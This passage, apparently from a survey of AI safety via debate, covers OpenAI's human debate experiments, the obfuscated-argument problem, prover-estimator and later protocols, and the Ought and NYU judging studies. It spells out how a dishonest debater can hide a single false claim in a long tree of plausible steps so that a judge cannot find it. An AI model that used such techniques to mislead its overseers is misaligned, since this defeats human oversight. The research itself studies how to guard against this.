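Another reader considered the coin-toss problem fatal and suggested using yes-or-no questions instead. Bob and his partner would both answer, and Alice would win if they disagreed. She would gain nothing by challenging a consistent opponent, and her partner wouldn't need to guess anything. But the reader acknowledged that Alice could ask about something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well answer differently. Bob and his partner could also agree to always say yes. A third suggestion was to reverse the question at random for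 one of them, so that always saying yes would sometimes produce a contradiction.

These are problems with the human substitute, and a saved copy of a model would avoid most of them. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler team version with no guessing. A teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the question in the debater's place. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes, but an honest debater can probably also suffer for a teammate's misunderstanding.

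### Assuming that one debater is honest

Under the 2019 rules, the team told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest and never misled them. If a judge finds convincing evidence that a debater has lied, that debater loses. If both debaters agree on something, the judge can take it as true. Looking for a lie is much easier for a layperson than weighing the overall strength of two arguments about physics.

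The assumption that one debater is honest was true in the experiments, because the team had assigned that role, but it might not be true in training. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy as long as judges prefer an honest debater to each kind of dishonest one more than half the time, no matter how badly they judge debates between two liars.

But a model has to learn the best strategy before it can play it, and early in training both debaters will probably be partly dishonest. If judges reward only complete honesty, a model that lies a little less than its opponent may gain nothing by it, so training may not reward gradual improvement. The team acknowledged that it had not resolved this. A reader suggested that the problem might partly solve itself, because if debates tend to end when someone catches a lie, the debater who lies more will usually get caught first.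 The same reader added that this depends on judges punishing lies even about side issues, since a debater in trouble will argue that the point is irrelevant.

Experiments with one reliably honest debater can't settle the matter, since they never show the judge two liars.

Cross-examination created another difficulty for training. A debater needs its copies to agree with one another, but it also needs to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy. The team compares this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players. Partners lose unless they both make the same move, but they can't coordinate secretly because their opponents will think of any method they use. The researchers suspected that the game had no stable solution, in which case training might never converge.

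### The changes made in 2020

The team kept revising the rules through 2020. By December it had a fix for each of the problems below, but not for long arguments containing an error that neither debater could find.

| Problem | Fix |
|---|---|
| Every claim in an argument is true, but together they mislead | Each round includes a further question that the debaters can recurse on: given everything in this round, which answer is better? |
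| Some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false | Debaters argue over which answer to a question is better, not over whether a claim is true |
| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question and the debate never ends | Debaters pay part of their score to choose where to recurse |
| An overconfident answer usually beats an accurate probability | A scoring rule penalizes overconfidence |
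| The honest debater knows that one of two claims is false but not which | Each answer takes the opponent's previous answers as given |
| Judges are inattentive or reason poorly | A screening test for attention and critical reasoning |
| The puzzle can mean more than one thing | A neutral question-definer says what it means |

The question about the whole round, which Barnes and Christiano call a meta-debate, is meant to counter dishonest debaters who break a problem down wrongly but make only true claims. It lets the honest debater attack the step from those claims to the answer, instead of having to choose one of the true claims to attack, as before.

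An old puzzle in philosophy prompted the change from judging whether claims are true to judging which answer is better. France has no king, so it is unclear whether "the king of France is bald" is false or just misconceived. Comparing answers avoids the question and lets a cautious answer beat a confident one. But Barnes told Filan that "better" invites arguments about what the judge ought to do. In American policy debate, teams sometimes argue that the judge has an ethical duty to vote for them whatever the facts. Barnes thought such arguments were hard to rule out, and that banning them might not be desirable because people will want to ask AI systems what they should do.

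When each debater accuses the other of a mistake, both know which mistake is real, even if the judge doesn't. The rules use this knowledge by asking the debaters, at the end of each round, whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose what comes next. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater chooses, and if both are, the system picks one of them at random. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake can give up points several times, because exposing it will win back more than they lost. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to find, so they can't recover the points they give up. If choosing didn't lose them points, a dishonest debater could keep asking pointless questions until the debate ended in a draw, and frequent draws would make the method much less useful.

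The scoring rule is for questions where the honest answer is uncertain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so training models to win will teach them to exaggerate.

Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by how strongly the outcome supports their answer over the opponent's. One measure of this is the logarithm of the debater's probability for that outcome divided by the opponent's. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. If it is false, they lose about 5.3, because they gave this outcome a probability of 0.01% and the honest debater gave it 2%. On average the dishonest debater loses about 0.09 per question. Models trained to maximize their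 expected score rather than their number of wins therefore do best by giving accurate probabilities.

Probabilities can still mislead when claims depend on one another. Suppose the dishonest debater shows that if A and B are both true, the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater is sure of their answer, so they know that A and B can't both be true, but they don't know which is false. If they give each a 50% chance, they seem to allow that both might be true. Under the new rule, they can say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that if A is true, B has a 0% chance.

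In August 2020, Barnes described the rules as somewhat complicated in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. Judges now had five minutes for the final round. Debating under these rules took practice, and Barnes offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. For the dishonest side, Barnes wanted volunteers who knew physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception", and believed that a dishonest debater should be able to win.

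## Long arguments whose error neither debater can find, 2020

OpenAI's rule changes mostly relied on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's mistake was. Recursion let the honest debater steer the debate towards the mistake, and cross-examination kept the opponent from moving it to another part of the argument. Neither rule helps an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where.

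Barnes and colleagues had already run into this by the end of 2019, and called it the long computation problem. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to go equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster, as long as its height doesn't change and it loses no energy. This seemed to mean that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but couldn't find the bad step.

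A judge might still have picked the right answer, because the perpetual motion argument is simple and persuasive. But the judge would have had to weigh two whole cases about physics against each other, which recursion was supposed to make unnecessary. Under the team's rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could use any slightly flawed argument that was too long or confusing for either side to find the error.

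The prime-counting debate has the same weakness, because Bob could catch Alice's two extra primes only if he knew the true count for each half of the range. Suppose instead that they both know the total but have to estimate the count for any range of more than about a thousand numbers. Alice estimates each half, sees that the estimates add up to two fewer than she needs, and adds one to each. Bob's estimates are no better than hers, so he can only guess which half to challenge. Each split halves the surplus Alice has to hide. After ten splits the range is short enough to count, and her claim about it is probably true. If the estimates are good, only about two of the 1,024 short ranges contain an error, and Bob will reach one of them by guessing about once in 500 debates.

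### A number that is hard to factor

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often deliberately make arguments, in ordinary language, whose errors neither debater could find. They called these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps and neither knows which very few are wrong. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take too much computation to find. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater might have a fairly general way to exploit this.

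The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. In 2020 no known method could find those primes in a reasonable time, but quick tests show that the number isn't prime. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether it has any smaller factors. The honest debater says that a test shows it does, and defends the test with a two-step proof that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and none above it.

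At least one of the dishonest debater's two claims is false, but for the number X both look equally likely to be true. An honest debater who could always tell which claim to attack could find the factors by repeating the process. The honest debater can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof about the test must contain one too.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds a mistake, that is evidence that the proof is sound, whereas nobody would expect to find the factors either way. Barnes told Filan that the proof also isn't very long, so the judge could probably have all of it checked. The problem is more serious when the honest argument is also long and its errors would be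 as hard to find as the liar's.

### Spreading one error over many claims

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for defending any false claim F in formal logic. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both A and A ⇒ F ("A implies F"), which together imply F. The implication A ⇒ F is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the debater's two claims is false, either A ⇒ F if A is true or A itself if it is not. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim is false.

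The dishonest debater then splits each claim in two. To defend A, they pick another even-odds statement B, and claim B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, they pick C, and claim C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). There are now four claims, and which one is false depends on the statements the debater picked:

| A | The other statement | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
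| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

The debater can split any claim G this way, using a new statement B each time. If G is true, then B ⇒ G and (B ⇒ G) ⇒ G are both true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. If G is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if B is true, the second if B is false.

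After k rounds of splitting, the tree has 2ᵏ claims at the bottom, and exactly one is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every branch reaches the false claim with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. The judge will therefore almost always see the debate end on a true claim.

In this form the recipe isn't much use to a liar, because it spreads the error out but the claims get longer with every split and never become simple enough for a judge to check. Barnes and Christiano suggest a looser version for debates in ordinary language. The liar picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be something an honest debater might say, and substantial enough that assuming it would help the liar if it were false. The liar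 claims that it's true and that it supports their answer, then defends both claims in the same way. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

The two researchers wrote out trees of such arguments for several physics puzzles, including the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could write one for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in a tree without examining every claim.

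### Honest arguments with the same shape

Honest arguments can also be long, so telling judges to distrust long, complicated arguments in which every step has to be right could count against honest debaters too. Barnes and Christiano tested this idea by writing out trees for the honest answers as well. The trees already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The honest argument about three icebergs had more than 20 claims by the time one branch reached something a judge could decide.

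In the parts they finished, the two debaters' answers to the final questions were very close, with the largest disagreement between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim about physics to favor the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

The judge has to be very confident in each step because small doubts add up. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 74% chance. At 96% per step, it has only a 29% chance. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge needs to be about 99.65% sure of each step. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument can therefore say that every step is probably fine but there is likely a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest debater has to say when facing an obfuscated argument.

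Checking a few steps barely helps the judge decide between the honest and dishonest arguments, because every step of the honest one is right and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. If the dishonest argument has 1,024 steps and one error, the judge would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen steps, allowing repeats, to have a 95% chance of finding it. If there were enough resources to do that, a debate would be unnecessary, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step.

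The honest debater may see that the opponent's argument is suspicious. Barnes told Filan that a convoluted argument about mechanics might look fishy to someone who knows that arguments about energy are usually simpler. But Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looks like, and a judge is in that position in most debates. A reader proposed letting the honest debater start a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the natural next step, but that an expert might be suspicious only because they have solved many physics problems and feel that this approach makes things messy. That feeling is hard to break down into claims that a layperson can check.

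The judge also can't reject an argument just because the debater reached the answer a different way. Experts use concepts and shortcuts that they trust from experience. To convince a layperson, they have to replace these with a much longer argument, and they may be no better than their opponent at finding mistakes in it.

### What debate could still check

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate's result is trustworthy only when the honest debater could find a flaw by choosing branches at random. This is possible if the argument is small, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion would be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. Debate might let people check arguments too long for them to read, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computing power available for training.

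With debaters limited to polynomial time, the researchers could trust only conclusions in MA, roughly the problems with a proof that a computer making random choices can check in polynomial time. This is much less than the theory had promised for debaters with unlimited computing power. They believed that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough for this. Experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure.

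They saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably spot flaws, and the other was to find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each answer in a debate. They thought theory or machine-learning experiments would be better for studying the second approach than more debates between people.

The evidence for such a large change of direction was thin. In the 2021 interview, Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this." The researchers had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could get good at producing them with practice. Barnes didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced, but remained pessimistic. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.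 Such a test could also miss the problem, because models might be better than people at building these arguments.

### Making the other debater find the error

The first partial solution, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), gave up recursion and had one debater write out the whole argument for the other to check. The honest debater never needs much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, but the argument has to be short enough to write out.

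A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), explores a way to keep recursion by testing whether the liar can do what they claim. In the factoring example, the honest debater could secretly multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the opponent about the product. If the copy falsely claims to know that the product has no factors in some range, the honest debater can show that the claim is false because they know the factors. But making up a test question with a known answer is sometimes as hard as answering the original question. The post gives an example based on cryptographic hash functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to run backwards.

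*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different tasks. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, argues that its estimated probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the next round.

In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's probabilities for the parts don't fit the earlier probability for the whole and the prover correctly predicted the direction of the error. Predicting the wrong direction loses points. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. The points at stake grow each round so that an honest prover who finally catches an error by the estimator can win back everything lost earlier.

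An obfuscated argument might have 100 subclaims, one of them false. An honest estimator doesn't know which one, so it gives each a 99% chance of being true. To score well, the prover has to find a subclaim for which 99% is badly wrong. Only the false subclaim qualifies, and the prover doesn't know which it is either. The estimator therefore wins, whereas under OpenAI's rules an argument stood if neither side could find its flaw.

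The proof that an honest estimator can always do this shows that suitable probabilities exist and that a fairly small circuit could produce them by consulting the prover's own strategy. But the procedure for constructing the circuit requires the right answers as input, so nobody can run it. The bound on the circuit's size also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The proof therefore guarantees a fairly small circuit only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

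### The price of stability

The rule that defeats a dishonest prover can also defeat an honest one. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false, without saying which, and so give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. The honest prover can point only to an error of one percentage point in each subclaim's estimate, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

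Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ times ε probability of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. In their example, an argument claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would take errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all 100 of its subclaims being right, ρ is 100.

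A prover defending a true answer will lose if that answer has no stable argument. The protocol still doesn't reward lying, so its inventors say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Their first version defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

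In a comment on a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the 2020 report. The difficulty in those examples was telling a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one, and anyone could already avoid being fooled by rejecting both kinds. The protocol's stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The honest physics trees seem to have been largely of this type.

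Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, thought the result should matter to most people who knew about the problem, unless they had already realized that it affected only honest arguments. The disagreement is mostly about how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that true answers have stable arguments when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but do not establish how often that happens in practice or whether a judge could tell that the evidence was independent.

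Barnes also raised doubts about the 2020 findings. The honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments from separate lines of evidence. It was also plausible that the method for constructing obfuscated arguments wouldn't work for every false claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized.

### A limit on any set of rules

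*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob doesn't need to know where the error is. He can win immediately by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that one.

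Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, and that a majority would be enough to establish it. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single error would reverse the majority, so she loses for making a claim that is too sensitive.

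Over d rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 1,024. Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments if each claim rested on 99 papers. This protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the 2025 protocol encourages honesty on average across many questions.

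The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better if it uses only people's judgments and not how they arrive at them. A procedure that asks too few questions will almost always miss some set of errors that would reverse the conclusion. If an argument splits each claim into two necessary parts, ρ is 2, and ten rounds lead to 1,024 final claims. Being right at least 90% of the time then takes about 820 human judgments, not many fewer than judging every final claim. This supports Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion, drawn from a handful of physics puzzles, that debate can handle small or robust arguments but that clever rules won't extend it to long, fragile ones.

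Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might overcome this limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes had hoped for something similar in 2025. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a lemma is right, so if a long proof contained an error, they would know which part to examine. A protocol that could identify such cases could accept the honest proof and reject the obfuscated argument about factors.

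Experiments have made less progress. Irving agreed with Barnes in 2025 that the experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate in training with AI feedback, leaves to future work "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers can't be checked automatically.

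## Early experiments on texts: a short story at OpenAI, movie reviews at Ought

Before OpenAI's team settled on physics puzzles, it tried debates about texts. The debaters had the whole text, and the judge saw only limited quotations from it.

Barnes described debates of this kind, about a short story, in a 2022 comment on *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), a post about NYU's first debate experiment. Barnes's team had concluded that debate wouldn't work robustly on such questions. Barnes gave two reasons and linked to the debates' trees of claims, but didn't report how often judges were right. The comment is therefore better evidence about why debate might fail on stories than about how often it does. Christiano replied that it was a shame people don't normally publish early-stage and negative results.

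### Readers who can't say why

Some questions were about whether the story implied something it never stated. According to Barnes, the debaters didn't really know why they believed a text had a particular implication. They started with expectations about what the story might mean, which a debate can't really justify. They then adjusted these expectations in response to style and word choice, often without being able to tell which words had changed their minds.

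Suppose the question is whether a narrator has forgiven her father. A careful reader is sure that she hasn't. Asked for evidence, the reader points to a line where the narrator calls his visit "pleasant enough." The opponent replies that people often say this and mean it, which is true. The reader's confidence came mostly from the tone of many pages and from having read similar stories, but the debate is now about those two words.

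Recursion helps an honest debater only if they can break their own case into parts. Here the honest debater can't identify their own reasons, which is a different problem from an obfuscated argument, where they can't find the mistake in the opponent's case.

This may be partly a limitation of people. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that people may discard their reasoning once they have finished with it, because keeping it hasn't been particularly useful. Debate rewards a model for explaining itself convincingly, so a trained model might learn to keep better track of its reasons. But Barnes also expected models to have intuitions they couldn't defend. A model might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training, but an efficient model won't store a record of how well the rule worked on each example.

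### Ten weak quotations

Barnes's other reason was that the evidence may be spread over many quotations, each providing very little of it. Irving and colleagues had raised the same worry in 2018.

Suppose a quotation is 1.3 times as likely to appear in the story if answer A is right as it is if answer B is right. An undecided judge who sees it should favor A by 1.3 to 1, a probability of about 57%. If there are ten such quotations and they are independent, the judge can multiply the ratios to get 1.3¹⁰, or about 14 to 1 in favor of A, which is a probability of about 93%. But if the last nine only repeat the evidence in the first, all ten still favor A by only 1.3 to 1.

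In an intermediate case, where the ten quotations make only three separate points, they favor A by about 2.2 to 1. Ten independent quotations favor A by about 6 to 1 if each favors A by 1.2 to 1, and by about 29 to 1 if each favors A by 1.4 to 1. Few readers could say which of those two strengths a line of dialogue has.

The judge can't tell from the quotations whether they are independent. Suppose A says a character resents her brother, and the honest debater quotes ten curt remarks she makes to him. If she is friendly to everyone else and has a different reason to be polite on each occasion, each remark may add evidence. If she is curt with everybody, her manner explains all ten, and a reader who had seen the first would expect the other nine whether or not she resents him. The judge sees the same ten quotations in both cases, because the difference is in how she speaks to other people,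 in parts of the story the judge hasn't read.

Barnes suggested that the honest debater would have to split the case into two claims: that ten quotations each weakly support A, and that they are "additive rather than redundant." The judge can check the first claim by reading the quotations, but the second depends on the whole story. The dishonest debater can deny the second claim and quote a curt remark to a shopkeeper. If the honest debater answers with a kind remark to a neighbor, the judge is again adding up weak quotations. If the debate instead narrows to a single quotation, the judge sees evidence that favors A by only 1.3 to 1, when the ten together may favor it by 14 to 1.

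Bowman, whose group ran the NYU experiments, replied that the group had already accepted that debate would fail in some cases. The group wanted to know whether there were large families of questions on which debate would often reach a conclusion, and whether, when debate failed, it would at least end in a draw instead of a wrong answer.

### Ought's stepwise judges

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, was meanwhile studying whether many people could evaluate an argument together if each of them saw only a small part of it. If so, people might be able to check an expert's argument that was too long for any one of them to read.

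Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes its first attempts, which used music reviews. Two experts read a review and gave different answers to a question about it, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who could ask further questions before deciding which expert's answer to it was honest. The experts couldn't lie about what the review said or where a quotation appeared in it.

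This produced enormous trees of questions. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies that emerged were too specific to the rules of the game and to music reviews. It then let the two experts agree on a single path to explore, which made the procedure much more like a debate. By October 2019 Ought still hadn't shown that the method worked reliably, and it decided to test shallower arguments one step at a time.

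The resulting experiment, which Ought published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used movie reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then built an argument for it even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step of the argument.

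Each claim came in three versions. Depth 0 was the claim alone. Depth 1 added quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations for and against. Each judge of a depth-2 argument saw only one step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were.

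Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It doesn't report the total number of participants, but at least four people judged each step. For each step, Ought took a percentile of the probabilities they gave and compared that percentile with a cutoff. It accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| Depth | What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
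|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | One step of the argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The first two rows include two extra claims, for which Ought had too few depth-2 judgments.)

These accuracy figures are inflated because Ought chose the percentile and cutoff for each depth after seeing the data. Even the 55% at depth 0 is inflated, since those judges had nothing to base their answers on. When Ought simply asked people to guess whether each claim was true, they got 20 out of 51 right. The best depth-2 setting was also extremely strict. It used the 1st percentile, nearly the lowest answer anyone gave, so one very skeptical judge could cause a whole argument to be rejected. This setting rejected all but one of the false claims, but also more than half of the true ones.

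Ought drew two main conclusions. The first was that judges who see one step at a time can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones by spotting implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. With a less extreme method of combining judgments, nine of the arguments for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with only one of the arguments for true claims.

Second, judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the method was brittle. Ought compared three settings, in which accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. Judges also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average probability above 50% even when the expert thought the claim was false. Since every step had to pass, doubts about single steps added up, as they do in long arguments about physics.

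The results don't show that breaking an argument into more steps helped. Depth 2 did only slightly better than depth 1, and some of its judges had more text to read. The claims were also easier to support than most, because Ought's employees wrote them and were told to pick ones that suited depth-2 arguments.

### Where the judges went wrong

Ought reviewed the mistakes under one setting, in which nine false claims were accepted and 12 true ones were rejected. For eight of the nine false claims, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Eight also had steps too complicated to judge easily.

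One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a movie's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the movie's politics and was excited that the movie was spreading despite the ban. Both could be true even if the claim was false, and the reviewer was actually excited about the movie's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because Ought allowed only quotations in rebuttals and no sentence in the review described the gap in the argument.

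Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats," but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence that they were adults, including a mention that one had graduated from college, was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

Six of the 12 rejected true claims had the reverse problem, in that their evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small argument. One review describes how Ruth, a decent person, puts up with an old racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence is much evidence of whether the movie is good, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. Barnes thought debate would handle this kind of scattered evidence badly. Mistakes by the experts who built the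 arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

Not all of these errors count against debate, because Ought's judges, unlike judges in a debate, each saw only a fragment of the exchange and had to find any flaw without a debater to point it out. For the banned movie, an opponent who could write freely could say in one sentence that none of the subclaims shows the reviewer was glad about the politics. Being able to argue would help less with the supposed high-school activists, because the opponent would still have to convey evidence from all over the review.

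Ought suggested letting rebuttals make claims of their own, checking the experts' work and using larger trees, but it had not tried any of these. A reader named Wei Dai later commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), which announced the results, that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups. Ought had ended this line of experiments at the end of 2019 and gone on to build Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

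### Quotations without argument

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues tested how well judges can answer questions from quotations alone. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about short passages. For each possible answer, right or wrong, another model then picked the sentence it predicted would make the first model most confident in that answer. Mechanical Turk workers tried to answer the questions from the selected sentences, without seeing the rest of the passage.

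The questions came from RACE and DREAM, two sets of English exams for Chinese students. RACE questions are about written passages and have four possible answers, while DREAM questions are about dialogues and have three. Perez and colleagues used 100 questions from each set and collected five people's answers to each question in every condition.

In one test, people answered RACE questions after seeing a single sentence chosen to support one answer. With no sentence, they picked the right answer 52.5% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and any particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time. A sentence chosen to support the right answer led them to pick it 74.6% of the time, while one chosen to support a wrong answer nearly doubled how often they picked that answer, to 31.1%. Right answers were still much easier to support. Sentences chosen by people had almost the same effects.

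In the other test, people saw the sentences for all the answers together. One passage says that carelessness causes many big fires, that a lighted cigarette can start one, and that fires sometimes start on their own. People chose whichever answer a model's sentence supported when they saw only that sentence, but they correctly chose carelessness when they saw all four.

| What people saw | Correct on RACE | Correct on DREAM |
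|---|---|---|
| No passage | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| The opening sentences | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Sentences with wording similar to the question | 69.2–69.7% | 77.5–79.1% |
| Sentences a person chose without supporting any answer | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences chosen by models supporting different answers | 65.7–73.2% | 70.0–83.8% |
| The full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

When the best of the competing models chose the quotations, people got most of the benefit of reading the whole passage from about a fifth of its sentences. But they did about as well when a person chose relevant sentences without taking sides. With 500 answers per condition, differences of two or three percentage points could easily be chance. The quotations seem to have helped mainly by showing people the relevant part of the text, and there is little sign that competition between the answers added anything.

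These conditions also made the judge's task easier. The RACE passages averaged only 18 sentences, and a single sentence often came close to stating the answer. Ought's reviews show how a genuine quotation can mislead when the context that corrects it is spread over the rest of a text, and in a 5,000-word story that context can be spread much more widely. Even so, quotations from such stories later helped NYU's judges a little, although the accompanying arguments did not.

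## NYU's first experiment: one argument for each answer

The exam passages in these tests were short enough to read in a minute or two. A research group at New York University wanted to know whether people could answer questions about texts they didn't have time to read, with the help of arguments and quotations from someone who had read them. In April 2022 the group published its first experiment, a single-turn debate in which judges saw one argument for each of two answers.

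### Reading time as expertise

The group was working towards sandwiching experiments, an idea from 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with much that is outdated or wrong. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice from it without consulting doctors or the medical literature. Doctors check the results only at the end. The model is "sandwiched" between people who know less than it does and people who can tell when it is wrong. If the untrained group can match the doctors, the same technique might work on questions that no human expert can check.

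The NYU group created an expertise gap with reading time in place of medical training. Bowman described the goal as getting people to answer hard questions reliably about a text of around 5,000 words, without anyone spending the roughly 20 minutes it takes to read it. The experts, who have read the text, answer about 90% of the questions correctly. This gap is easy to create, and the experimenters can prepare the answer key in advance.

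A full sandwiching experiment would have used a language model to write the arguments. Bowman explained that models of the time were too limited on long texts, so the group hired skilled people instead and paid them to be persuasive. If their arguments didn't help, a weaker model's arguments probably wouldn't either.

### The questions

The questions came from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models could understand long texts. The best model they tried got 55.4% of the questions right. QuALITY has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, about 381 texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. The question writers read the whole text first and earned a bonus for every question that was clear but hard to answer by skimming.

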